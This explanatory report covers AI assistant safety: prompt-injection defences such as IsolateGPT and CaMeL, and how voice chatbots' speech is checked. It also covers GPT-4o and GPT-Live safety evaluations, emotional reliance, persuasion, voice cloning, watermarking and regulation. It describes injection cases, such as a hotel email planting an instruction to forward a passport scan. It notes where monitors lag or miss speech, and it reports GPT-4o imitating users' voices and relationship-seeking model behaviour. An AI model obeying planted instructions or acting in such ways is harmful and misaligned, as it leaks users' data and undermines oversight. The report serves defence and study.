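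Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter design in *IsolateGPT*. Their system gives each app its own language model and memory in a separate compartment called a spoke. A trusted central program, the hub, receives the user's request and selects the spoke to handle it. Each app's description and returned data stay in its own spoke, so they can't rewrite the instructions for another app.

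Apps sometimes need to work together, as when a travel app needs a date from a calendar. In IsolateGPT, the spokes exchange messages in a fixed format through the hub, with the user's permission. In one test case, a ride-hailing app tried to alter the fare that a competing app reported. The attack worked when both apps shared a model, but not when IsolateGPT kept them apart.

The researchers report that their system protected against many of the attacks they tried and lost no functionality compared with a similar system without isolation. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three-quarters of the test queries. These results come from a research prototype tested against attacks its designers chose, so they are better evidence that the design can work than of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

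Isolating apps from each other also does little when the attack and the private data are in the same app. The hotel's malicious email and the passport scan may both be in the traveller's inbox. If the email app can also send messages, the attacker needs nothing outside that app's spoke.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with that case by separating the user's instructions from the data, wherever the data comes from. It uses two language models. The first reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees the emails or web pages involved. The second reads those, but has no tools and can only extract information.

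Suppose the traveller asks the system to find the hotel's check-in time and send it to Maria. The first model writes a program with these steps:

1. Find the latest email from the hotel.
2. Have the second model extract the check-in time.
3. Look up Maria's address in the traveller's contacts.
4. Send the time to that address.

If the hotel's email contains an instruction to forward a passport scan, the second model may treat it as legitimate, but it can't add a fifth step. It can at most return a bad value for the check-in time.

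A bad value can still do harm, so CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. The software that runs the program checks this information against written security policies before every tool call. If a task did take the recipient's address from the hotel's email, a policy could block the message or require the user's approval. Conventional programs have used similar tracking for decades, and CaMeL's contribution is to apply it to plans that a language model writes.

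On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the defence. "Provable" means that the guarantee follows from how the software runs the program, not from a model having resisted a particular list of attacks. The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and a false check-in time would still reach Maria.

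A drop of seven percentage points in completed tasks is easier to justify for an assistant that can send money or read medical files than for one that only suggests restaurants. Some of the lost tasks are ones people really want done. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever their manager's email says, the first model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email.

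Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If they are too loose, data can get out, and if they are too strict, the system keeps stopping to ask the user. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that frequent requests could lead people to approve them without thinking. But CaMeL can base its requests on where data came from, which is a better reason to ask than a general rule about risky actions. It tracks that the address came from a stranger's email, and telling the traveller this in the prompt would give them a much better chance of keeping their passport scan private.

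## How a chatbot speaks and how its speech is checked

A confirmation card appears before the passport scan is sent, and the traveller can take as long as they like to read it. Speech leaves less time for checking, because listeners notice a pause of a second or two, and a sentence can't be taken back once they have heard it. How well a platform can check a chatbot's speech depends on whether the words ever exist as text and, if so, how long before the user hears them.

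Someone who has been drinking wine might ask ChatGPT aloud, in slurred speech, whether it is safe to take another sleeping tablet. The words alone call for a careful answer. The slurring makes the question more urgent, but the system can take it into account only if it still has the audio when it works out a reply.

### A chain of three models

ChatGPT's original voice mode transcribes the question, generates a reply with a language model and reads it aloud with text-to-speech (TTS). Each stage waits for the one before it.

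The waiting slows the conversation, but it means a filter can check the text of the question before the language model answers it, and the text of the whole reply before the user hears any of it. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this design for work that involves many approvals, because the developer can put fixed rules between the stages. If a check takes two seconds, the user waits two seconds longer but hears nothing that failed it.

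The filter and the language model also receive the same transcript. If the transcription turns "fifty milligrams" into "fifteen", both receive the same error, so the filter at least checks the question that the model answers.

The slurring is lost at the first step, transcription. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) lists tone and pacing among the cues that chained systems ignored. The question looks the same in the transcript whether the person is sober or barely awake. The TTS model receives only the words of the reply, so it may read a serious warning in a cheerful voice.

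### One model that takes turns

In Advanced Voice Mode, a single speech-to-speech model replaced the chain of separate models, and a small program called a turn detector signaled when the user seemed to have finished speaking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o, the model OpenAI used for this in 2024, responded to audio in 320 milliseconds on average, about as long as people take to respond in conversation.

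The model now receives the user's slurring along with the words. A text filter receives only a transcript, which a separate process makes and the model never uses. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the text of the user's latest words can arrive after the model has started to reply, so the filter may still be checking the question when the user is already hearing the answer. If the transcript has "fifteen" where the user said "fifty", the filter also checks a safer question than the one the model answers.

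A check on the reply has a little more time, because OpenAI's server produces audio faster than it plays. If the model takes four seconds to produce a twelve-second answer, the last words are ready eight seconds before the user hears them, and software can delete audio that hasn't played yet. The opening words play almost as soon as they are produced, so a reply that begins "Yes, you can take another" may cause harm before a check can stop it.

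The check also needs an accurate transcript of the reply. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a later speech-to-speech model, gpt-realtime-2, that sometimes broke into nonsense. The logged transcript stopped mid-sentence at about the point where the model went wrong, but the participant heard the rest. If this single unconfirmed report is right, a filter that reads transcripts would have missed the nonsense.

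A model that receives sound can also draw conclusions that a transcript wouldn't support, such as who is speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and the released version refused in 98% of the test cases where it should have, up from 83% for an early version. OpenAI also wanted it to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence but to answer cautiously about their accent, and it handled questions about such traits correctly 84% of the time.

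### A model that listens and speaks at the same time

GPT-Live, the full-duplex model, has no separate turn detector in its audio path. It determines many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. If the user adds "actually, I've already had three" during the reply, GPT-Live can stop and change its answer. The Batch's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) lists earlier full-duplex models, including Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024.

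Reliable text is hardest to get in this design because both sides may be talking at once. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI's server separates the overlapping speech into messages, using partial transcripts and timing to infer who is speaking. The newest message's words, timing and the speaker it's attributed to can change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once one side has talked for long enough.

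Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still process separate messages, so OpenAI has to choose between early text that may be wrong and reliable text that comes late. In an interview for InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), Uberti said the team had to "rethink how to feed voice data to our safety systems". He didn't describe what they changed.

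Outside developers receive the transcript in fragments. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives the example "What is", which covers a fifth of a second. Fragments can arrive unevenly, and no signal marks the end of a turn. A filter that checks each fragment by itself will make mistakes. If GPT-Live says "Don't" and then "take another tablet tonight", the second fragment reads like dangerous advice.

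OpenAI suggests that most developers run their checks while the conversation continues. When a check finds a problem, the application can send GPT-Live an instruction to stop and correct itself. According to OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, the instruction can't retract audio the user has already heard.

A stricter developer can have the application hold each stretch of audio until its transcript arrives, and play the audio only if the transcript passes a check. If the transcript is missing or the check takes too long, the application discards the audio. This restores the main advantage of the chain but also brings back some of its delay.

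It also creates problems the chain didn't have. A stretch of audio may end at a pause in the middle of an answer, so a check could approve "You can take another one" before "if your doctor has told you to" arrives. Speech the application discards stays in the model's context, so GPT-Live may carry on as though the user had heard it. OpenAI advises developers to test what happens after speech is discarded.

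### Delegation

At launch, the background model to which GPT-Live delegated harder questions was GPT-5.5. If GPT-Live delegates the question about the tablet, the steps are roughly these:

1. When the conversation starts, OpenAI's server opens a session with the background model and loads the context so far, to save time later.
2. GPT-Live passes on the question and keeps the conversation going.
3. The background model reads the relevant parts of the conversation, searches the web and writes a result.
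4. GPT-Live receives the result and tells the user in its own words.

The background model's result exists as complete text before GPT-Live speaks about it. Developers can run the background model themselves, which lets their application check the result, remove parts of it or discard it before GPT-Live receives it. But GPT-Live might still give its own answer while the check is running.

GPT-Live may also change the wording, because OpenAI trained it to paraphrase the results it speaks. For example, a filter might approve "Do not take another tablet tonight", but the user might hear "I'd probably hold off for now". When the wording must be exact, such as in a notice that a company is recording the call, OpenAI advises developers to play prerecorded audio.

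The slurring can get lost again at this stage. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* explains that delegation doesn't automatically send audio to the background model. That model may be far better than GPT-Live at answering questions about drug interactions, but unless the text mentions how the user sounds, it will answer as if they were sober.

Long conversations have a similar problem. When GPT-Live's context is more than 90% full, the developer version replaces it with a new one containing the original instructions, the recent messages and, if available, a summary of the older messages. The summary might mention that the user took a tablet an hour ago, but it is less likely to describe how they sounded.

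A check can use sound only if the developer sends it the audio. OpenAI describes sending a copy of a call to a second audio model to distinguish people from answering machines. A safety check could presumably work the same way, but the developer would have to pay for a second model and decide what to do when the two models' results conflict.

### The voice classifier in GPT-4o

OpenAI had already built one check that works on sound. While testing GPT-4o, it found rare cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice in its reply. A transcript can't show this, because the words may be ordinary.

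OpenAI's first safeguard was to train GPT-4o on replies in a few preset voices made with voice actors. The second was a classifier, a separate program that compared GPT-4o's output with the chosen voice during the conversation, as the output was being produced. If they didn't match, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation. OpenAI also built filters to detect and block music.

OpenAI reported the voice classifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real deviations that set off an alarm. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and recall was 1.0 in both cases.

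A recall of 1.0 means the classifier caught every deviation in the test, but it could still miss others. OpenAI didn't publish how many deviations it tested. If the test included 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The precision figure is easier to misread because it depends on how common deviations are. They were surely much rarer in real use than in OpenAI's test, so normal conversations probably made up more than 4% of those the classifier ended.

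OpenAI didn't publish the mix of its test set either, so this calculation assumes that half the clips were deviations. In a set of 1,000 deviations and 1,000 normal clips, the classifier would catch all 1,000 deviations. These would make up 96% of the alarms, so there would be about 1,042 alarms in total (1,000 ÷ 0.96). About 42 of the 1,000 normal clips would therefore set off a false alarm, a rate of about 4.2%.

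Suppose that in real use only one clip in 1,000 is a deviation. The classifier would flag that clip and about 42 of the 999 normal ones, so about one in 43 flagged clips, or 2%, would be a deviation.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of deviations among the test clips. If only a tenth of the clips were deviations, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.5%, and about 18% of the alarms in real use would be right, so most would still be false.

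The classifier can still be worth using, because a user who loses a normal conversation can start another, while someone who suddenly hears their own voice answering them may be quite frightened. OpenAI accepted that it was ending more conversations than necessary, especially in languages other than English, and called this a product quality problem. Under the half-and-half assumption, the false-alarm rate in other languages would be about 5.3%.

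### Testing with synthetic speech and transcripts

To detect harmful content, OpenAI ran its existing text moderation over transcripts of users' requests and GPT-4o's replies. It blocked output in certain high-severity categories, and also when the transcript of a request contained erotic or violent language.

OpenAI reused its text tests to find out whether GPT-4o's safety training carried over from text to speech. It turned the written prompts into audio with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, gave the audio to GPT-4o, and scored a transcript of each spoken reply. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio. It avoided unnecessary refusals 81% of the time with text and 82% with audio.

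The training evidently carried over well, although unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%. That is a relative increase of 40%, but OpenAI did not report how many prompts it used, so the difference could be due to chance.

These scores describe clean speech, since a TTS system wouldn't normally slur the question about the tablet or add the sound of a running tap. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests may miss intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o behaved less safely when the audio was poor or noisy, or when someone interrupted. These conditions are normal for a person using a phone in a kitchen, so the figure in everyday use was probably somewhat below 93%.

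Accents seem to have been a smaller problem. OpenAI repeated a safety test with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no overall difference in GPT-4o's behaviour. Synthetic speech can also make a model look worse than it is, because a text-to-speech system may garble a prompt that contains code or equations. OpenAI avoided or rewrote such prompts.

Scoring only the transcript leaves out how the reply sounds. "You shouldn't take another one" gets the same score whether the voice is firm or joking. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because it may be more evocative or harmful than the same content in writing. If that is right, a transcript-only score will miss some of the harm.

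### GPT-Live's safeguards and test results

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on both sides of a conversation as it happens. When the checks detect possibly unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. If a conversation involves self-harm, ChatGPT can offer a crisis helpline.

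Ending the conversation is a much more serious step here than it was for the voice classifier. It prevents further bad advice, but it may also cut off someone who has taken too many tablets and has nobody else to talk to. OpenAI published no precision or recall figures for these checks, and no measure of how much unsafe speech a user hears before a check triggers. If emergencies are rare, even a fairly accurate check will interrupt many people who are in no danger.

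OpenAI did publish scores for the models' replies, using two sets of prompts. The first set came from recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI removed ineligible recordings and reduced the personal information in the rest. For the second set, it used its safety policies to generate text aimed at difficult cases, then converted the text to speech. In each pair below, the first score is for Advanced Voice Mode and the second is for GPT-Live. Higher scores are better.

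| Category | Full model, real prompts | Mini model, real prompts | Full model, synthetic prompts | Mini model, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
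| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes these scores as the share of queries that the models flagged, but OpenAI scored how safely the models responded. A score of 0.96 for self-harm therefore doesn't mean that GPT-Live spots 96% of people at risk. OpenAI also chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the score doesn't mean that 4% of ordinary conversations about self-harm go wrong.

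OpenAI also chose the real prompts in a way that favours the new models. It built the set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses. A test built around one model's weak points tends to make almost any other model look better, even one that is equally good overall. This can hardly explain all of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour, but it may explain part of it.

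Real recordings should be a better test than synthetic speech, since people mumble and change their minds. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. This description doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test is weak evidence of how it handles slurred speech or a noisy room.

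Before release, people inside and outside OpenAI also tried to make the models misbehave, in several languages and with the system's other safeguards switched off. They began with a version that had no safety training. OpenAI used their findings to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and two more rounds followed as it improved the safeguards. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust but gave no figures for these rounds.

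Emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on the chatbot for emotional support, still has the lowest score on real prompts for both GPT-Live models. The full model scored 0.82, down from 0.88 for Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it isn't statistically significant, so a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

That may be correct, but it isn't evidence that nothing got worse. Failures rose from 12% to 18% of the prompts, on a test that should have favoured the new model. A small test can easily miss a real decline of that size. By a standard calculation that treats the two models' results as independent, a six-point difference becomes significant at about 270 prompts, so OpenAI probably used fewer.

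On synthetic prompts, the same score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI notes that its real prompts often have longer histories, more ambiguity and users who keep pushing, while the synthetic ones test clearer risks. Reliance on a chatbot usually builds up over many conversations, so the real prompts are probably the better guide in this category. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by running a larger test on real conversations and publishing the number of prompts.

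## What a humanlike voice changes for users and for impersonation

OpenAI's score for emotional reliance is based on the chatbot's replies. To learn whether people come to depend on a chatbot that speaks, researchers have to follow users for weeks and compare them with people who type. A lifelike voice also makes impersonation a concern, because the software that produces it can often copy a real person's voice.

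### OpenAI's early worries about attachment

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice might lead people to treat the model as a person. Some early testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks looked harmless but wanted to know how such feelings might develop over longer periods.

OpenAI was also concerned that a natural voice could make people trust language models too much, since the models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. It thought that users might come to need other people less, which could comfort a lonely person but might affect healthy relationships. It also suggested that manners might change, because GPT-4o lets users interrupt whenever they like and most people dislike being interrupted.

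The system card included no measurements of these effects. The voices have since become more humanlike, and GPT-Live now says "mhmm" while the user is talking. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred it to Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. People can judge in that time whether a voice is pleasant, but it is far too short to show whether anyone becomes dependent on it. OpenAI says it is adding longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance now that GPT-Live is in use.

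### A four-week trial of text and two voices

The best direct evidence comes from a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

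*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the same trial. The neutral voice sounded professional, and the engaging one sounded expressive. Participants received a daily email with a survey and a prompt to discuss with the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (use that looks compulsive or unhealthy). They detected no significant effect of either text versus voice or the type of conversation on any of these measures, although the conversations differed between groups.

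This result is evidence against the idea that a humanlike voice quickly makes most people dependent, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a difference of that size small, but it could still matter in a product with many millions of users.

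A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that voice was associated with better emotional well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. This seems more favourable to voice, but it is hard to interpret because participants decided how long to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them a mode.

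Suppose an expressive voice leads cheerful people to talk for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing the hour-long talkers with the hour-long typers would make voice seem beneficial even if it had no effect on them. The comparison of whole groups avoids this problem, and it found no significant effect.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever mode they used. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to show more dependence and problematic use.

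Heavy use may have harmed these people, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start also tended to have worse outcomes, which makes the second explanation at least plausible. Researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random to separate the two. A group with no chatbot would also help, since all nine groups in this trial had one.

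### Emotional conversations in ordinary use

Outside the trial, people choose for themselves whether to use voice. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, looking for signs such as expressions of loneliness, requests for support and pet names. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

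Standard Voice Mode, which can't hear the user's tone, set off the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode. If a more lifelike conversation were the main cause, Advanced should have set them off more often. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have got used to Advanced, which was new at the time.

Much of the gap between voice and text probably exists because people use them for different things. People usually type when they want a spreadsheet formula and talk when they want company on a walk. Longer conversations were also more likely to be marked as emotional, because a single emotional message was enough to mark the whole conversation.

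Phang and colleagues also compared a random sample of Advanced Voice users with heavy users, chosen from the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day. Emotional signs were generally more common among the heavy users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in each group did. Advanced Voice was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who never went there.

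A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. This limits what a trial of 981 people can show. If one user in a thousand were at serious risk of dependence, the trial would be expected to include about one such person, and the average across all participants would hide what happened to them.

A model's behaviour may matter more than how it sounds. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. More relationship-seeking behaviour raised users' distress at separation by about 6 percentage points and their reliance by about 2.7. Attachment was highest at moderate settings, so a chatbot can have this effect without being effusive.

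*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no detectable effect of warmth on reliance in an experiment with 407 people, but it defined reliance as following an assistant's advice over an expert's in a fictional scenario. In the steering study, reliance included wanting to talk over problems with the AI between sessions, which a warm manner seems more likely to encourage. Neither study was designed to compare speech with text, but they do suggest that a voice assistant that says it misses the user deserves more attention than one that only makes realistic breathing sounds.

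### Whether a spoken argument is more convincing

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Some participants heard an audio clip and others held a conversation, and the speaker was either the model or a person. OpenAI then measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences.

The model's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for the model's conversations and -0.72% for its clips, so the clips' effect was slightly in the wrong direction. OpenAI gave no margins of error, and both effects may well have been zero.

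OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as just inside medium risk. The ratings come from different experiments, so they don't show that people find text more convincing than speech. The text test covered opinions on selected political topics and compared the AI with articles by professional writers. Some of OpenAI's outside testers thought false claims might do more damage when spoken, especially if a user told the model to speak with emotion.

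Newer models argue much better, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. The AI shifted opinions on British political issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did.

Speech might reduce the AI's lead over human debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Under those limits, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

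At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say. Conversations in the first experiment typically included six such replies and lasted 14 minutes, so speaking the replies would take nearly 12 of those minutes. Few people would listen to that much speech, and a human opponent could speak just as fast. This is only a guess at what a spoken test would find, since a good voice may persuade in ways that don't depend on the number of claims.

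The same caution applies to the study's most striking result, that AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The fundraisers had to type, although most of their experience was presumably in speaking to people.

The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day may hear the same argument again before the first effect has worn off.

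Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. Speech could make this worse, because a listener can't skim back over an answer, and someone driving can't look anything up.

### People who benefit from speech

For some people, speech is the only practical way to use a chatbot. Typing is hard for someone with a severe tremor, and an adult who never learned to read can't use a written answer. A blind person can already use a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, but asking a question and hearing a short answer is usually easier than moving through a page of text.

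OpenAI says that GPT-Live waits while the user thinks, which should help people who speak slowly, whereas Advanced Voice Mode's early interruptions are particularly annoying for someone with a stammer. It is still unclear how well GPT-Live works for people with speech impairments, because we can't infer much from OpenAI's accent test about how a model handles speech after a stroke.

Other groups gain less. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Live may have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages, which matters most to people who can't read and so depend on speech. Blind users could also lose a feature when OpenAI retires Advanced Voice Mode in December. That mode lets them point a phone's camera at a tin and ask what is inside, which GPT-Live can't yet do.

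Any safeguard against attachment should take into account people who rely on voice. A daily limit on voice use would be a minor nuisance for most users, but it would limit all use of ChatGPT for someone who can't type.

### How a short recording becomes a voice

GPT-4o's preset voices show how voice cloning can work. The model received a short sample of an approved voice in its system message, the instructions that come before a conversation. During training, OpenAI rewarded replies in that voice. A model trained this way may also be able to imitate anyone whose recording replaces the sample.

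This is why OpenAI did not let users upload a clip for GPT-4o to copy, and warned that allowing this could help fraudsters impersonate people. In rare cases GPT-4o imitated its user, probably for the same reason. The user's speech was in the context along with the approved sample, and the model copied the user's voice instead.

OpenAI's Voice Engine needs about 15 seconds of someone's speech to produce new speech in a similar voice. OpenAI announced it in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also watermarked the audio. One partner used Voice Engine and an old school video to give a young patient a version of the voice she had lost to a brain tumour.

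OpenAI also advised banks to stop using a customer's voice as proof of identity. This was good advice however carefully OpenAI released Voice Engine, because fraudsters could use the voice cloning products that other companies were already selling.

GPT-Live has a fixed set of voices, as GPT-4o did. When testers tried to make it clone voices or impersonate people, OpenAI found that it followed the company's policies by default. A preset voice can still deceive people, since a caller who claims to be from a bank doesn't have to sound like anyone in particular.

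### The dispute over the Sky voice

A chatbot's voice can also resemble a real person's without any cloning. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson. Johansson had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

Johansson said in a public statement that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week. It said that another professional actress had voiced Sky in her natural speaking voice, and that it had never meant Sky to resemble Johansson.

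The Washington Post later reported, based on documents and interviews, that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first approached Johansson, and that the casting call hadn't asked for anyone like her. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice or sought an imitator. It doesn't explain Altman's post, which invited the comparison that OpenAI then rejected.

A US federal appeals court considered a similar case in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency had hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in an advertisement after Midler refused the job. The court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful in California. Johansson did not sue OpenAI over Sky, so no court has ruled on whether an unintended resemblance, reinforced by a film reference, could also be unlawful.

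The voice classifier could not have prevented the dispute, because Sky would have been one of the approved voices. Someone has to check whom a new voice sounds like before approving it.

### How well listeners recognise a clone

People are not good at detecting synthetic speech, even when they know to listen for it. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic clips in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who detected the synthetic ones 73% of the time. Hearing synthetic examples beforehand improved their performance only slightly.

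Newer voice clones are harder to spot. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. When listeners heard a clone alongside a recording of the real person, they judged the two voices to be the same speaker about 80% of the time.

The second figure is more relevant to fraud. A mother who gets a call from her son listens for whether it sounds like him, and usually has no reason to wonder whether a computer produced the voice. A bad phone line can also hide small faults that listeners in an experiment might notice. But she knows how her son talks and what he would ask for, while the people in these studies mostly judged strangers' voices.

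Her best defence is to hang up and call her son on the number she already has, or to ask for a word the family agreed on earlier. Neither check depends on how the voice sounds, so both work equally well however good the clone is.

### What an audio watermark can show

Software can try to identify synthetic speech when listeners can't. One way is to look for an audio watermark, a pattern that the generating system adds to the sound. It should be too faint for people to hear but clear enough for a matching detector to find, even after someone compresses the file or adds some noise.

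Google DeepMind developed SynthID, a family of watermarks for AI-generated material. The audio version converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, adds the watermark to it, and converts the result back into sound. Because the watermark is spread across the recording, a detector may still find it after someone cuts out part of the file.

OpenAI has included a SynthID watermark in supported GPT-Live audio since 31 July 2026, both in ChatGPT and in products that developers build with the model. Anyone can upload a supported audio file to OpenAI's public verification tool to check for the watermark, and organisations can build the same check into their own systems.

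If the tool finds the mark, the recording very likely contains audio from a system that uses it. This could help a newsroom that receives a suspicious clip. But harmless audio from ChatGPT, such as a bedtime story, also carries the mark, so finding it doesn't show whether anyone intended to deceive. It also doesn't show whether the words are true or who asked for them.

A missing watermark shows much less. The speech may come from a person, from another company's software, from GPT-Live before 31 July, or from a file that someone altered heavily enough to damage the pattern. A result of "no watermark found" is therefore no evidence that the mother was talking to her son, and calling it "authentic" would be a serious mistake.

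GPT-Live is also an unlikely source of cloned voices because it speaks only in preset ones. Criminals who want to copy the son's voice will choose software without a watermark. Even if the clone carried a watermark, the mother would need a recording of the call and time to check it, and she may have sent the money by then. Watermarks are more useful for recordings that spread online, where someone can check a clip before publishing it.

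### Rules on synthetic speech

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it so that software can detect it. Amendments to the Act gave providers a few extra months to comply for systems already on the market. GPT-Live was one of those systems, but OpenAI added its watermark two days before the original date, probably because of the requirement.

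Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. It is obvious to someone who taps the Voice button in ChatGPT, but may well not be to someone who phones a clinic and hears a voice that says "mhmm". A person or company that publishes a deepfake, such as a cloned voice that would pass for the real speaker, must disclose that it is one, though the duties are lighter for satire and art.

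In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so a caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's prior consent. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million.

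The ruling gives regulators and recipients a clearer case against such callers, but it has less effect on a fraudster abroad who hides the source of the call. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law in civil cases. A judge could in principle decide that the law doesn't cover AI voices, although "artificial voice" seems a natural description of them.

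In the United States, voice likeness is mostly a matter of state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, against unauthorised commercial use. It can also make a company liable for supplying a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of people's voices or likenesses. That provision probably wouldn't cover a general voice assistant, but it might cover an app that sells celebrity impressions.

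Some states have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

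Whether ChatGPT's voice mode counts as a companion under this California law depends on how people use it and how a court reads the definition. The law excludes smart speakers that only carry out voice commands and don't sustain a relationship or provoke an emotional response. That exclusion fits an older assistant that sets timers better than one that remembers a user's earlier conversations about a divorce.

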